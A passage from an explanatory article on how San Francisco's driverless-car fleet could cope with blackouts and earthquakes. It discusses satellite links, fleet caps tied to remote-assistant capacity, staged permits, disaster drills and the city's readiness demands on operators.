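Smith asks whether Waymo's cars can communicate over several phone networks and without phone masts. A satellite link does not depend on the local power supply. It may not carry enough data for live video from hundreds of cars, but it could still deliver a short order to pull over. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires the automated driving system (ADS) to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself, according to the commentary on the Wuhan stoppage. Stopping in the middle lane of a ring road would presumably not satisfy that rule, but much depends on how inspectors test it.

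A cap on the number of cars would limit the damage from any cause, including unforeseen ones. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, proposes limiting driverless cars to 5% of California's ride-hailing vehicles. He has an obvious interest in such a limit. A statewide percentage also would not prevent a repeat of what happened in December, because hundreds of cars could still gather in one district.

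A cap based on an operator's capacity to help its cars would fit the problem better. In the queue example, the largest fleet that the assistants can support without a backlog is:

15 answers a minute × (10 minutes driving + 2 minutes for an answer) = 180 cars

The operator could then run more cars in the area only after it had hired more assistants or shown that its cars requested help less often in a blackout. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes issuing permits in stages, with performance standards for each stage, and this test could be one of them. But the city can't impose it, because the state issues the permits.

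A tight cap also gives up some of the cars' safety benefit on ordinary days. Waymo told the hearing that its cars had 88% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. A temporary limit only on nights with a storm warning or a large crowd would keep most of that benefit, but it would leave the city exposed to events that come without warning.

### Practising for an earthquake

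An earthquake could combine all these causes. It might cut the power and the phone network, block roads with rubble, fill the streets with people and keep retrieval crews from getting to work. It would affect San Francisco's roughly 1,000 Waymo cars within the same minute. City supervisors criticised Waymo's use of assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but this would be an advantage after an earthquake in California because those assistants could still work, provided the cars could reach them.

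Koopman suggests that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, and cities that have come to depend on driverless cars. In July 2026, Mayor Lurie asked the state to require proof of readiness before companies launch or expand a service. "Prove it before you deploy it," he wrote, in a letter quoted by EVwire. Lautier lists four abilities that Lurie wants the companies to have:

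- clear or move a car stuck in a traffic lane immediately
- change routes and service areas in real time
- send local agencies data on stopped cars
- show that they can handle large gatherings

A drill with twenty cars on a test site would check whether officials know whom to call and how to move a car, but it could not reproduce a queue of hundreds of requests. To test that, an operator could replay the requests of 20 December in simulation, scale them up to the fleet it expects to have in two years, and measure the longest wait. It could also disconnect a few empty cars at a time on real streets, without warning the office, and record where each one stops. The results would show whether cars that lose the network mostly park themselves at the kerb or stop in their lanes, and the operator could use them to estimate roughly how many streets the same failure would block with the whole fleet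 on the road.
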